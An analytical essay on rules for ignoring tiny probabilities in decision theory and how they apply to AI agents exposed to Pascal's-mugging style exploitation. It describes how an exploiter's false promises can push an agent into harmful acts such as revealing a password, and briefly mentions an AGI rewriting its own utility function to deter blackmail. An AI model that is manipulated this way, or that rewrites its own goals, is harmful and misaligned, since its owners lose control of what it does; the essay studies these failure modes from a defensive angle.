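Monton argues from the fact that each person has only one life. Maximising expected utility can leave someone with a high probability that their life will go badly, for a tiny chance that it will go extremely well. Rethink Priorities illustrate the point with two options. One pays 990 for certain. The other has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying a million and otherwise costs 10, so its expected value is 990.01. Over millions of trials, the occasional million would make up for the losses, but someone who takes the gamble only once will almost certainly lose 10 when they could have had 990.

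The argument is persuasive for a person who faces a gamble once, but not for a fleet that faces the same gamble 10^12 times a day. A threshold is also crude. To refuse the gamble in the example, an agent would need an ε above 1 in 1,000, and it would then also ignore a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, which few people would want.

Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that rationality does not require an agent to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. He reasons that no practical task can demand infinite precision, so a standard for choosing well must allow some tolerance. An agent that ignores outcomes below some positive probability can still meet that standard.

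He applies this to the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game in which the prizes alternate between gains and losses. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The expected value would be the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Added in that order, the terms give a total that approaches about 0.69, but in a different order the total can approach any number, so the game has no single expected value. Once the agent drops the unlikely results, only finitely many terms remain, and they have the same sum in any order.

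The appeal to tolerance is less convincing for the long-shot offer. A tolerance normally limits how far off the result may be, but ignoring one outcome with a probability of 10^-16 changes the offer's value from +99 to −1. Nicholas Smith may not need to defend that change. Kosonen notes that, on Smith's view, an agent facing finitely many possible outcomes could set the threshold below all their probabilities and so ignore none of them.

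Martin Smith gives a moral reason for ignoring very unlikely outcomes. Some people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. If every headache is equally bad, expected-utility theory can represent this view only by making a death infinitely bad. Any act that might kill someone then has an infinitely bad expectation, even a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend. A driver who ignores the tiny risk of a fatal crash can hold the view about headaches and still make the trip. Some philosophers avoid the problem by rejecting that view instead.

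### Splitting outcomes

How likely an outcome is depends on how finely one describes it. The walker in the umbrella example faces a 0.6 chance of rain, but if each possible number of raindrops counts as a separate outcome, each may have a probability below ε. Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as the same whenever the agent has no preference between them. The walker cares only about getting wet, so all the rainy results without an umbrella become one outcome again.

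Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a lottery in which merging outcomes of equal value does not help. A computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large number N, and the player receives that many dollars. If N is 10^11, each number has a probability of about 10^-11. The player can lose at most a dollar and wins about 50 billion dollars on average. But every number pays a different amount, so there is nothing to merge, and an agent with a threshold ε of 10^-10 ignores every possible result. A low enough ε would fix this, but no positive ε works for a dart that could land on any point of a board, if every point carries a different prize and has a probability of zero.

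The linked contracts can cause the same problem. Suppose each of the 50 contracts depends on its own fair coin, and every combination of results leads to a different level of wealth. If ε is 10^-10, an agent that accepts 33 contracts faces about 8.6 billion outcomes, each with a probability just above the threshold. Accepting a 34th contract halves the probability of each outcome, so the agent ignores them all.

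Pruss solves this by trimming extreme values instead of dropping outcomes. The agent finds the lowest value T that the option has at most an ε/2 probability of exceeding, and treats anything better than T as worth T. It does the same at the bottom of the range. In Pruss's lottery, this affects only the five highest and five lowest numbers, and the average hardly changes.

Trimming also gives each set of contracts a sensible value, but the agent still has 2^50 sets to compare. If the contracts all depend on the same 52 equally likely events, no outcome has a probability below ε, and the basic rule is no easier to apply than expected utility.

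### Dominated options

Suppose one option pays $1,000,000 if some very unlikely event happens and nothing otherwise, while another always pays nothing. The first *statewise dominates* the second, because it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in one. But if the event's probability is below ε, an agent using the basic rule is indifferent between them. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent that excludes a state also stops caring how probable that state is and how bad its outcomes are.

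The simplest remedy is to break ties by comparing the options' ordinary expected utilities, with no outcomes ignored. Kosonen calls this lexical discounting and the basic rule naive discounting. But the tie-breaker helps only when the options are otherwise exactly equal. Rethink Priorities imagine an agent that can have one of two free missile launchers, with chances of 1 in a billion and 1 in 2 billion of stopping an asteroid. With the tie-breaker, the agent takes the better launcher. If that launcher cost a cent more, though, the agent would take the worse one to save the cent.

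Lexical discounting can also lead an agent to choose a dominated option. In Kosonen's example, ε is unrealistically high, at 3%, to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Probability of the state | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A pays | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B pays | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is better than A in one state and equal to it in the others. With A, the agent ignores the 1% chance of $100 and is left with a 50% chance of $10 and a 49% chance of nothing, which is worth $5.05 after rescaling the probabilities. With B, it ignores a 2% chance of $100 and is left with equal chances of $10 and nothing, worth $5.00, so it chooses A. Raising one prize from $10 to $100 makes the option look worse because the larger prize is too unlikely to count.

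An agent can avoid this mistake by ignoring unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes, which Kosonen calls state discounting. It then leaves out the two middle columns for both options, finds a tie, and chooses B on ordinary expected utility. But the agent has to decide which possibilities to group into one state, and the sensible grouping depends on the options it is comparing. Kosonen shows the difficulty with a random number from 1 to 100, an ε of 2%, and three options:

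- X pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Y pays $10 whatever the number.
- Z pays $1,000 on a 1, and otherwise $1.

When the agent compares X and Y, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is just enough to count. X is worth $20, so the agent prefers it. When it compares Y and Z, it ignores the number 1 and prefers Y's $10 to Z's $1. When it compares Z and X, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because Z pays different amounts on them. The agent ignores both and prefers Z's $1 to nothing. It therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and a trader can lead it around this cycle, as the dean did with the job candidate.

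The agent could group states by looking at the whole menu at once. Adding Z to a menu of X and Y would then switch its choice from X to Y, even though Z is not the option it wants. If it instead compares each option with the status quo, it again chooses the dominated option in the example with A and B.

The remaining two versions use the whole range of possible results. In stochastic discounting, the agent multiplies the smallest possible gain by the chance of gaining at least that much. It then adds the increase to the next possible gain, multiplied by the chance of reaching that level, and continues until the chance of reaching the next level is below ε. It treats losses the same way. Both A and B have a 51% chance of at least $10, and neither has a 3% chance of $100, so both are worth $5.10 and the agent uses the tie-breaker to choose B. In tail discounting, the agent orders the outcomes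 from worst to best, removes probability ε from each end, and rescales the remaining probabilities. The agent again chooses B.

| Version | What the agent ignores | Problem it solves | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Outcomes less likely than ε | Long shots decide everything | Splitting; indifference to dominated options |
| Lexical | The same, except to break ties | Indifference to dominated options | Still prefers some dominated options |
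| State | States less likely than ε | A's victory over B | Cycles, choices that depend on the menu, or dominated options |
| Stochastic | Levels of gain or loss that it is less than ε likely to reach | Splitting; the failures of dominance and cycles above | Needs a zero point; breaks Independence |
| Tail | The best and worst slices of probability ε | The need for a zero point | Breaks Independence |

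In stochastic discounting, the choice of zero point affects how a machine responds to the repeated hazard. Take a machine with a total utility of 2 × 10^12 and an ε of 10^-10. Losing 10^12 units would leave it well above zero, at a level it is certain to reach, so the loss counts in full and the machine refuses the shortcut. It also refuses the long-shot offer, because it has only a 10^-16 chance of reaching the level of the prize. If the same machine starts at zero, the loss takes it to a negative level with a probability of 10^-11, which is below ε, so it ignores that level and takes the shortcut.

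The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so whether the machine gets the right answer here depends on where the zero happens to be set. Kosonen prefers to measure gains and losses from the status quo, which removes the need for an absolute zero. The machine then takes the shortcut wherever it starts. In some other cases, however, this version recommends an option even though another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

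### Ignoring the abnormal

Martin Smith proposes a threshold based on abnormality instead of probability. An agent may ignore possibilities that are too abnormal, and a possibility is more abnormal the more explanation it would need than its opposite, given the agent's evidence. It would take a great deal of explaining if a stranger who demands a wallet really could order a nuclear strike, but a win for ticket 4,817 in a fair lottery would need no explanation, since some ticket had to win.

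This solves the splitting problem. The numbers in Pruss's lottery are each improbable but not abnormal, so the agent counts them all. The agent also cannot make an ordinary event ignorable by dividing it into parts, because under the axioms Smith uses, an event is exactly as abnormal as its least abnormal part.

An agent following this rule still drops the ignorable states, rescales the remaining probabilities and maximises expected utility, so it can be indifferent between two options when one dominates the other. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* offers two replies. The first is to accept this indifference, because an agent that may ignore a state may also treat two options as equal when they differ only in that state. The second is to break ties by ordinary expected utility. Since this agent excludes the same states for every option, the tie-breaker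 rules out all dominated choices.

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object that the agent may ignore severe dangers, such as building materials that release unusually high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. If someone knows only that such materials release little radon on average, a bad batch would need no special explanation, so they have to take the danger into account. But if inspectors have tested and cleared the batch, a high level would need explaining, and ignoring that possibility may be reasonable.

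The same distinction gives the right answer for the repeated hazard. If the 10^-11 chance of disaster is simply the known accident rate, the machine must count it and refuse the shortcut. Engineers usually have this kind of evidence. Smith's rule also protects an agent from muggers and far-fetched stories, but not from fair lotteries with enormous prizes. If the prize in the long-shot offer depends on a fair draw among 10^16 tickets, a win would be no more abnormal than any other result, so the agent must count it and accept the offer.

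It is also harder to program than a rule about probabilities because, besides probabilities and utilities, a machine would need a ranking of how much explanation each possibility requires.

### Small chances that add up

Rethink Priorities describes an example from Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is on course to end all life on Earth. A billion people can each make a moderate sacrifice that lowers the risk by one in a billion. If they ignore probabilities below 1 in 100 million, each of them considers only the sacrifice and does nothing. In another version, each person can fire a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the asteroid. If they all fire and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one missile hits is 63%.

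In a related objection, published in the journal *Mind* in 2016, Yoaav Isaacs argued that an agent that neglects small probabilities can accept an arbitrarily high risk for an arbitrarily small reward. Nicholas Smith replied in the same journal, and Monton responded later. According to Kosonen, both hold that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Pruss likewise proposes trimming the results of whole policies instead of single decisions, so that a chance that comes up often enough is no longer small.

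With ε at 10^-10, a machine that treats the fleet's daily choices as one decision does refuse the shortcut. Ten uses carry a combined risk of just under 10^-10, which the machine would still ignore. Eleven uses carry a risk of about 1.1 × 10^-10, so the machine counts the loss and values the eleven together at −99.

But the same reasoning can lead the agent to accept the long-shot offer. If the agent expects to receive it slightly more than a million times, its chance of winning at least once is above 10^-10. Always accepting then means giving up about a million units for an expected gain of about 100 million, so the agent accepts every time and almost certainly loses the million units.

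Defenders could say that this is correct, since the chance is no longer negligible, but they would then have to explain which choices belong together. An agent that groups too few choices accepts the hazard, but grouping enough to avoid it leads the agent to pursue long shots too. Monton's argument about having only one life suggests grouping everything a person will ever choose, but a fleet of machines has no such natural limit.

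Kosonen finds another difficulty when the choices belong to different people. Under a threshold rule, a person operating the only asteroid defence system should decline to fire, but a person with an identical system should fire if enough others have one too. One launch may do the same amount of good in both cases. The others might also be far away and impossible to influence, so it is odd that their options change what this person ought to do.

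Chappell instead argues that nobody should ignore the asteroid case, because everyone knows how the missiles work and what each one's chance of success is. With Pascal's mugger, the low probability reflects doubt about whether the money could have any such effect. Rethink Priorities build on this distinction to defend the threshold. They argue that evidence is often too coarse to tell a probability of 10^-15 from one of 10^-18, and that an agent may round such numbers down to zero because it cannot make good use of them.

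This is a better reason for a threshold than a dislike of long shots. It gives the right answer in the asteroid case, but does so by giving up much of what the threshold was meant to do. The chances in the St Petersburg game and the long-shot offer are known exactly, so an agent that rounds down only vague probabilities would pay any price for the game and accept the offer.

### Paying to cross the line

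A threshold makes tiny differences in probability matter a great deal. If a prize is good enough, an ε chance of it beats a modest sure gain, but a slightly smaller chance is worth nothing. An agent with the smaller chance would pay a fixed sum to raise it to ε, no matter how small the increase. Because the rule gives no weight to prizes whose probability is just below the threshold, however large they are, it is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. Their paper *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* argues that the alternatives to timidity are recklessness and intransitivity.

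Kosonen regards this violation of Continuity as tolerable, since the agent at least gets a better chance in return for its payment. A vague threshold, or one that reduces probabilities gradually as they approach it, would also weaken the effect. Kosonen is more troubled by a money pump that exploits violations of Independence. Every version in the table violates Independence and is vulnerable to such a pump.

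In Kosonen's example, ε is 2%, and the agent starts with a ticket for a draw. There is a 98% chance that the ticket pays $1. Otherwise it turns into a coin flip, in which the agent either wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. The ticket therefore has a 99% chance of paying $1 and a 1% chance of costing a million. An exploiter who owns nothing else of interest proposes two trades:

1. Before the draw, the agent may swap its ticket for an identical one and pay half a cent. If it does, the trading ends.
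2. If the agent refuses and its ticket turns into the coin flip, it may hand back the coin flip for nothing.

The agent reasons backwards from the second trade. By then the chance of losing a million would be 50%, far above ε, so it would hand the coin flip back. Refusing the first trade therefore gives it a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing, which is worth 98 cents. The identical ticket, after the fee, has a 99% chance of paying 99.5 cents and a 1% chance of costing a million. The agent ignores the 1% chance, so it values the ticket at about 98.5 cents and pays the half cent. If it had refused both trades, it would have had the same ticket and half a cent more, however the draw and the coin turned out.

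Judging similar choices together does not help, because the series happens only once. Kosonen considers several other escapes:

- A short-sighted agent, which gives no thought to its later choices, refuses the first trade and accepts the second. It loses nothing here, but a reversed series of trades takes its money.
- A resolute agent plans to refuse both trades and sticks to the plan. If the ticket turns into the coin flip, it must then accept a 50% chance of losing a million when it could walk away with nothing lost. The example works just as well with a loss of any size.
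- An agent could refuse ever to pay for a plan that it could have for free. It then rejects the first trade and hands back the coin flip, which seems sensible. But if the exploiter changes the odds on the new ticket very slightly, the two tickets are no longer identical and the policy does not apply.

Resolute choice is the usual defence for rules that break Independence, so its failure here is a serious loss. The money matters less, because with ε at 10^-10 instead of 2%, the exploiter would have to charge less than a ten-billionth of a dollar for each dollar that the ticket pays. A designer should worry more that the agent pays to give up a free chance to escape disaster, which Kosonen finds irrational whether or not anyone profits from it.

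A defender can reply, as Kosonen acknowledges, that this begs the question. Anyone who ignores small risks will prefer the ticket with the 1% risk, and calling that preference irrational restates the objection to ignoring them. Agents that count every probability can also be exploited if their utilities are unbounded. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Isaacs showed in 2021 that such agents violate a version of Independence for infinitely many lotteries, and so face money pumps.

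## Setting the threshold by the agent's own chance of malfunction

Most thresholds have little justification beyond the answers they produce. According to Rethink Priorities, Monton chose his by working backwards from the $50 he was willing to pay for the St Petersburg game. Someone who would pay only $20 needs a threshold about a billion times higher, and they have no way to settle which threshold is right.

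In *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026), Razdan bases ε on the chance that the agent's own reasoning has failed. No machine is perfectly reliable, and Razdan holds that an agent should not act on possibilities less likely than its own breakdown. The paper appeared as a preprint on 7 January 2026. Amity University's *Program Schedule* (2026) lists Razdan's talk for 19 February at a conference in Noida, India, and the engineering association IEEE later published the paper.

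### How a false promise changes a choice

Razdan's main worry is deception. Suppose an agent would rather not do X, because X leads to an outcome O with negative utility. An exploiter promises a reward R if the agent does X. If the agent thinks there is a probability p that the exploiter will pay, then

EU(X) = p × (U(R) + U(O)) + (1 − p) × U(O) = p × U(R) + U(O).

The bad outcome happens whether or not the exploiter keeps the promise, so the promise adds p × U(R) to the expected utility of doing X. If walking away has a utility of zero, the agent does X whenever the promised reward is worth more than −U(O)/p. For example, if a machine would lose 50 units by handing over a password and gives the exploiter a one-in-a-billion chance of being honest, any promise above 5 × 10^10 units is enough to make it hand the password over. The exploiter can always promise more, because it never has to deliver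 the reward.

An exploiter can use the same trick to reverse any preference the agent has for A over B, by promising a large enough reward for choosing B. Razdan concludes that an exploiter can rearrange the agent's whole ranking, which amounts to rewriting its utility function. In *An offer you can't (rationally) refuse*, an honours thesis at the University of Sydney, Chalmers (2017) had already argued that such offers can reorder an agent's preferences. Chalmers also recommended Nicholas Smith's rule of ignoring very small probabilities to prevent this.

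The exploiter's promises change the agent's choice without rewriting its utility function. The agent chooses B together with a chance of the reward, but it still prefers A to B alone and returns to A when the promises stop. Employers change what people do in much the same way by paying wages. The exploiter's offer is a problem because the agent gives up A and almost certainly never gets the reward, and the exploiter can repeat the offer as often as it likes.

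Razdan also assumes that an agent will want to keep its preferences as they are. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an exception. A highly capable machine that fears blackmail might give itself an enormous dislike of giving in, and let potential blackmailers see the change, because it expects that deterring threats will serve its present goals. An expected-utility maximiser has no such motive to protect itself from false promises. It estimates that each offer is worth accepting and would expect to lose by becoming an agent that refuses, so the designer has to provide the protection.

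A generally competent agent can still make this kind of mistake. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system could have a stable flaw that seldom or never matters in ordinary use but leads to obviously bad decisions when an adversary looks for it. Expected-utility maximisation with unbounded utilities fits that description well.

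Razdan considers having the agent reject dominated options and use expected utility for everything else. This does not help, because accepting the offer is better if the exploiter is honest and worse if not, so neither option dominates. The agent then falls back on expected utility and accepts. Razdan therefore adopts Nicholas Smith's rule, under which ε can vary with the agent and the decision but must never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. This limit keeps the agent from ignoring every outcome, a danger that the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951.

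### A threshold taken from reliability

Razdan's Cognitive Skepticism Hypothesis is that the agent's reasoning is systematically defective, or that the agent has fundamentally misperceived the decision it faces. Possible causes include hardware faults, sensor hallucinations, corrupted software and malicious deception. A designer can estimate the probability of such a malfunction from component failure rates and past errors. Razdan suggests it might be 10^-10 or less for a well-designed system.

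The agent should then disregard any hypothesis less likely than malfunction, so ε must be at least as high as the malfunction rate, though a designer may set it higher for safety. Razdan reasons that malfunction better explains any apparent evidence for such a hypothesis, because malfunction was more likely to begin with and could have produced the same observations. Razdan calls the hypothesis dead, a term borrowed from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and compares the threshold to the event horizon of a black hole because no evidence can bring back a hypothesis that has fallen below it.

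The idea is attractive because ε doesn't depend on what anyone has promised. An engineer who had never heard of Pascal's mugging could care how often a machine fails, and could measure it. If the argument worked, it would give the threshold a kind of justification that Monton's threshold lacks.

But the figure depends heavily on what counts as malfunction. A stranger who promises a thousand quadrillion days of happy life is almost certainly lying. If deception counts, the probability of malfunction in that conversation is close to 1, and so is ε. If only hardware faults count, 10^-10 may be realistic for a single calculation, but a machine also has to perceive its surroundings and interpret what it is told. A machine that misreads one situation in 10,000 would have Buffon's threshold. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million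 risks. A machine that fails once in 100,000 decisions would ignore those risks.

The upper and lower limits on ε can also conflict. In Pruss's lottery, even the most likely outcome has a probability of only about 10^-11, and Smith's condition requires ε to be no higher than that. If the agent's malfunction rate is 10^-10, ε must be at least 10^-10, so no value satisfies both limits. Razdan does not say which limit to relax.

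A machine with ε set to 10^-10 takes the shortcut in the repeated hazard. Lowering ε to 10^-12 would prevent this, but Razdan's account does not allow it, because ε must not be lower than the machine's malfunction rate.

Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than the agent malfunctioning, and that engineers can handle the rest outside the agent's everyday decisions, using other thresholds. In fault-tree analysis, for example, they break an accident into component failures that are common enough to measure, then combine the rates. This division of labour is sensible, but it undermines the reason for the threshold. Engineers and their software surely make mistakes more often than once in 10^11 attempts. If they can still make good use of a probability of 10^-11, so can an agent that reads their report.

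### Evidence for an unlikely hypothesis

Evidence can revive a dead hypothesis, as an everyday example shows. A machine reads a twelve-digit serial number from a label. Before it looks, each possible number has a probability of 10^-12, a hundredth of the machine's malfunction rate of 10^-10. If the machine is working, it is certain to read the correct number. If it is malfunctioning, suppose it reports one of a million numbers left over in its memory, and that the number it reported is among them. The chance of that reading under malfunction is then 10^-6.

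By Bayes' theorem, the agent multiplies the ratio of the starting probabilities by the ratio of how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. With H for the hypothesis that the label carries this number, M for malfunction and E for the reading,

P(H | E) / P(M | E) = (10^-12 / 10^-10) × (1 / 10^-6) = 10^4.

The serial number was at first a hundred times less likely than a malfunction, but it ends up 10,000 times more likely than one, so the machine should believe the label. If Razdan were right, the machine could never learn this number, or any other fact that was equally improbable beforehand.

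If malfunction starts out k times as probable as a hypothesis, the hypothesis becomes more probable than malfunction when it gives the evidence more than k times the probability that malfunction does. For Razdan's claim to hold, malfunction would have to predict every possible observation almost as well as the true hypothesis does. That is impossible because the probabilities it gives to different observations must add up to 1, so a fault that could produce almost any reading makes each particular reading unlikely.

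Deception is a different problem. Someone who controls a machine's sensors can feed it exactly the evidence that a false story predicts. Because this evidence is easy to fake, the machine should be slow to believe the story, however impressive the evidence looks. The same suspicion would apply to a story with a prior probability of 10^-8, which is safely above the threshold.

*Pascal's Muggle*, an essay on extremely low starting probabilities, treats it as a flaw that no evidence could overcome them. In its example, a stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for $5, and the listener gives the claim a probability below one in that number. The stranger then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear in the sky, but the listener apparently has to go on believing that the offer is bogus, because no evidence anyone could gather would be strong enough. A probability of 10^-10 can be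 overcome, since 34 correct predictions of a fair coin favour a hypothesis that foretold them over luck by a factor of 17 billion.

A designer could drop the claim and apply ε only to an agent's probabilities after it has updated on the evidence. The machine would then accept the serial number. But Razdan needed the claim to explain why ignoring unlikely possibilities does no harm, so the designer would need another explanation.

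Razdan's other argument is that an agent that takes such a possibility seriously must take malfunction even more seriously, which would undermine its confidence in its own decisions. Suppose the agent facing the long-shot offer does take malfunction into account. If m is the probability of malfunction, accepting is better than refusing by

(1 − m) × 99 + m × D,

where D is the average difference between accepting and refusing when the machine is malfunctioning. With m at 10^-10, malfunction changes the decision only if D is below about −10^12. Nothing about malfunction in general suggests that accepting would be so much worse, or even that D is negative. If D is zero, the agent should accept. If D could be enormous in either direction, the agent can't tell what to do about the offer, but then it can't tell whether to carry an umbrella either, since an even smaller D would reverse that choice.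 The possibility of malfunction therefore gives the agent no special reason to ignore the prize.

An agent's fallibility can even raise the probability it should assign to an unlikely outcome. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses an election model that gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model might be flawed, a reader should move back towards the probability they would have given without it, which is 50%. Similarly, suppose a machine calculates the chance of an accident as 10^-11, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the accident has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 10^-9, a hundred times the calculated figure. The machine should therefore give the accident more weight because it might be wrong, whereas Razdan's rule would have it ignore the accident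 for the same reason.

### Promises above the threshold

Razdan turns the proposal into three design norms:

- Epsilon-screening: before the agent compares its options, a filter treats every outcome with a probability below ε as impossible.
- Utility bounding: where a goal has a natural upper limit, such as a feasible maximum of human welfare, the designer builds that limit in. Razdan recommends this but does not require it.
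- Calibrated priors for deception: the agent estimates how often offers are malicious, updates the estimate with experience, and may use it to adjust ε.

According to Razdan, no one can exploit an agent that screens its options in this way, because the agent disregards the promised reward. But this holds only for promises that the agent finds less likely than ε. If ε is 10^-10 and the agent gives a promise of 10^11 units a probability of 10^-9, the promise adds 100 units of expected utility, so the machine that would lose 50 units by revealing its password still reveals it. An exploiter who knows about the threshold only needs to make a promise believable enough to exceed it.

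Screening can still limit the damage. Suppose the agent divides the probability it gives a promise by ten each time the promised reward grows a hundredfold. If it gives a promise of 10^13 units a probability of 10^-10, that promise adds 1,000 units of expected utility. A promise of 10^15 units then has a probability of 10^-11, and the agent ignores it. An exploiter can make the agent give up at most 1,000 units per offer, whereas without the threshold there would be no limit. But if the agent gives every large promise the same probability of 10^-9, the threshold sets no limit.

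The threshold itself also makes the machine exploitable. Without deceiving the machine, an exploiter can pay it 1 unit to run a 10^-11 risk of losing 10^12, and the machine accepts because it ignores the risk. This is the repeated hazard, except that someone arranges it deliberately. Kosonen's money pump against threshold rules also works here.

The norm about deception acts closer to the source of the problem, because an agent that trusts strangers less has a lower p. But experience lowers p slowly. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no opinion and then sees n false promises and no true ones should give the next promise a 1/(n + 2) chance of being true. A thousand false promises lower the probability to about one in a thousand, and it takes about a trillion to lower it to 10^-12. To reach such a low probability sooner, the agent needs to know something about the world,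 such as how hard it would be for anyone to deliver the reward.

Raising ε in response to deception seems a mistake, because the agent applies the same ε to hazards. Someone who wanted the agent to ignore a one-in-a-million danger could flood it with bogus offers until ε rose above 10^-6. Lowering the agent's trust in the offers avoids this risk.

### The work of finding small probabilities

Razdan rates the rule as highly tractable. The filter is quick because it makes one comparison per listed outcome. But the agent must know each outcome's probability, or at least whether it is above or below ε, and finding this out can take most of the computation.

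When an agent has no formula for a probability, it can simulate the future many times and count how often the event occurs. If an event has a probability of 10^-10, the chance that it never turns up in n simulations is (1 − 10^-10)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 30 billion. An agent therefore needs about that many simulations without seeing the event to conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below 10^-10. At a thousand simulations a second, that takes almost a year.

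The method still runs in polynomial time, because for a fixed ε the number of simulations does not grow with the size of the problem. But the number does grow as the machine becomes more reliable. A malfunction rate of 10^-12 would require a hundred times as many simulations, which would take about 95 years at the same speed. Engineers can estimate an event's probability much faster when they know how the event would come about, as with a fault tree or a run of coin tosses.

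The malfunction rate raises the same difficulty. Showing by testing alone that a machine fails less than once in 10^10 decisions requires checking about 30 billion decisions with a method more reliable than the machine, and finding no failures. We can't rely on the machine to report its own rate, because a faulty machine might get that wrong too.

A defender can answer that agents that rely on simulation already miss rare events, so they hardly need a filter. An agent that runs 1,000 simulations before each choice has a one-in-ten-million chance of seeing an event with a probability of 10^-10. It will almost always refuse the long-shot offer because the prize rarely appears in its simulations, and almost always take the shortcut because the loss rarely appears either. In about 10,000 of the fleet's 10^12 daily decisions, the loss would appear in a simulation, and the machine would estimate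 the risk at one in a thousand and refuse.

So for agents like these, screening has almost no downside and almost no effect. It matters more when somebody describes the unlikely outcome to the agent. A mugger who promises a reward makes the agent consider an outcome that a thousand simulations would never have produced. The agent must then judge whether an unheard-of claim has a probability of 10^-9 or 10^-11, and running more simulations doesn't help with that.

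### Committees of machines

Razdan suggests that several agents deciding together could safely consider smaller probabilities than any one of them alone, much as engineers add backup systems. If three independent agents each malfunction with probability 10^-10, the chance that at least two do so at once is about

3 × (10^-10)² = 3 × 10^-20.

The committee's threshold could then be more than a billion times lower than that of a single member.

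The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. Three copies of the same program share its bugs, and may share a power supply or a source of false information. If there is a 10^-12 chance of a fault that affects all of them, the committee fails with a probability of about 10^-12, however small the chance of independent failures is, and adding more copies does not lower it. The committee is still a hundred times more reliable than one machine, but far less reliable than it would be if failures were independent.

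The three cases give different answers to the test decisions if each threshold equals the malfunction rate:

| Who decides | ε | Long-shot offer | Repeated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 10^-10 | Refuses | Takes the shortcut |
| Three independent machines | 3 × 10^-20 | Accepts | Refuses the shortcut |
| Three machines with a shared fault | 10^-12 | Refuses | Refuses the shortcut |

Only the committee with the shared fault refuses both. The independent committee, the most reliable of the three, accepts the long-shot offer because the prize's probability of 10^-16 is now well above ε. A designer could keep ε higher, since the malfunction rate only sets a minimum for ε, but would need another reason to do so.

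On Razdan's view, an agent should refuse long shots only because it might be malfunctioning. As engineers make it more reliable, it becomes willing to accept bets with smaller and smaller chances of success. A perfect reasoner would ignore no probability, however small, and would give Pascal's mugger the wallet. This is awkward for anyone who thinks refusing long shots is right in itself.

### What the evidence can resolve

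Hayley Clatterbuck, writing for Rethink Priorities, bases a threshold on the limits of an agent's evidence, which would remain even if the agent never malfunctioned. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. An agent with evidence this coarse may treat a probability of 0.50001 as 0.5, and likewise 0.00001 as zero.

In Monton's example, a mugger promises a billion dollars in return for a wallet. But if the victim refuses, a second mugger might come along and offer two billion. Whether the victim should hand over the wallet to the first depends on which of these stories is more likely and by how much, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell. Monton thinks people should prefer life-changing decisions that a tiny change in their probability estimates would not overturn.

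Razdan also compares the limits of decision theory to those of a microscope, but sets a single limit for every question an agent considers. The resolution of evidence varies by question. Physicists can measure some very small probabilities precisely, while forecasts of the next century are crude. An agent that follows Clatterbuck's approach therefore counts the loss in the repeated hazard, where the accident rate is known, and refuses the shortcut. It also accepts the long-shot offer, since it knows those odds exactly. An agent that uses Razdan's single limit takes the shortcut and rejects the offer.

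This proposal is better founded than the other, because imprecise evidence limits what an agent can do with a probability, whereas a small chance of malfunction need not. But imprecision alone doesn't favour rounding down to zero. If the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid lies between 0 and 1 in 900 million, the agent could just as well use the top or middle of the range. Rethink Priorities concede that cases like this cast the most doubt on rounding down.

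Their reply draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss, who holds that an agent may act on any probability within the range and may choose which one for practical reasons. Missing a chance to stop the asteroid would be much worse than wasting a missile, so the agent should use a higher probability. It has more reason to round down when unlikely possibilities favour different actions. For example, if a terrorist might also steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth, no choice is obviously cautious.

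The reply resolves the asteroid case but gives the mugger a new way to exploit Pascal. Suppose the mugger threatens to torture a quadrillion people unless Pascal pays. Wrongly dismissing the threat would be far worse than losing a wallet, so by the same reasoning Pascal should act on the higher probability and pay. Defenders can point out that paying might also lead to disaster, perhaps by encouraging worse muggers. Whether Pascal should pay then depends on which remote possibilities he happens to think of.

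Rethink Priorities themselves raise another difficulty. Some model of the world will nearly always give an unlikely event a probability of zero, so an agent that may act on any model its evidence leaves open may always round down. They also admit that someone must still decide how coarse the evidence has to be before the agent may round. They consider this progress because the agent can at least consult something other than its own taste, and they allow it to reconsider a probability it has rounded to zero when the stakes change.

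An agent's expected lifetime could also set the threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* develops this idea and notes that it makes some sense for people in constant danger to care less about remote possibilities than people who expect to live long. The essay starts with a convenient threshold that, by its own account, is probably too high, because it would suggest not wearing a seat belt. Still, this approach accounts for repetition, unlike the malfunction rate. If a fleet's lifetime is measured by its number of choices, a fleet that makes 10^12 choices a day would have a very low threshold and would take the hazard into account.

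### Language models and long shots

Razdan leaves testing different values of ε in simulated environments with deceptive actors to future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test, or one in which deployed language-model agents face a deceiver's long-shot offers.

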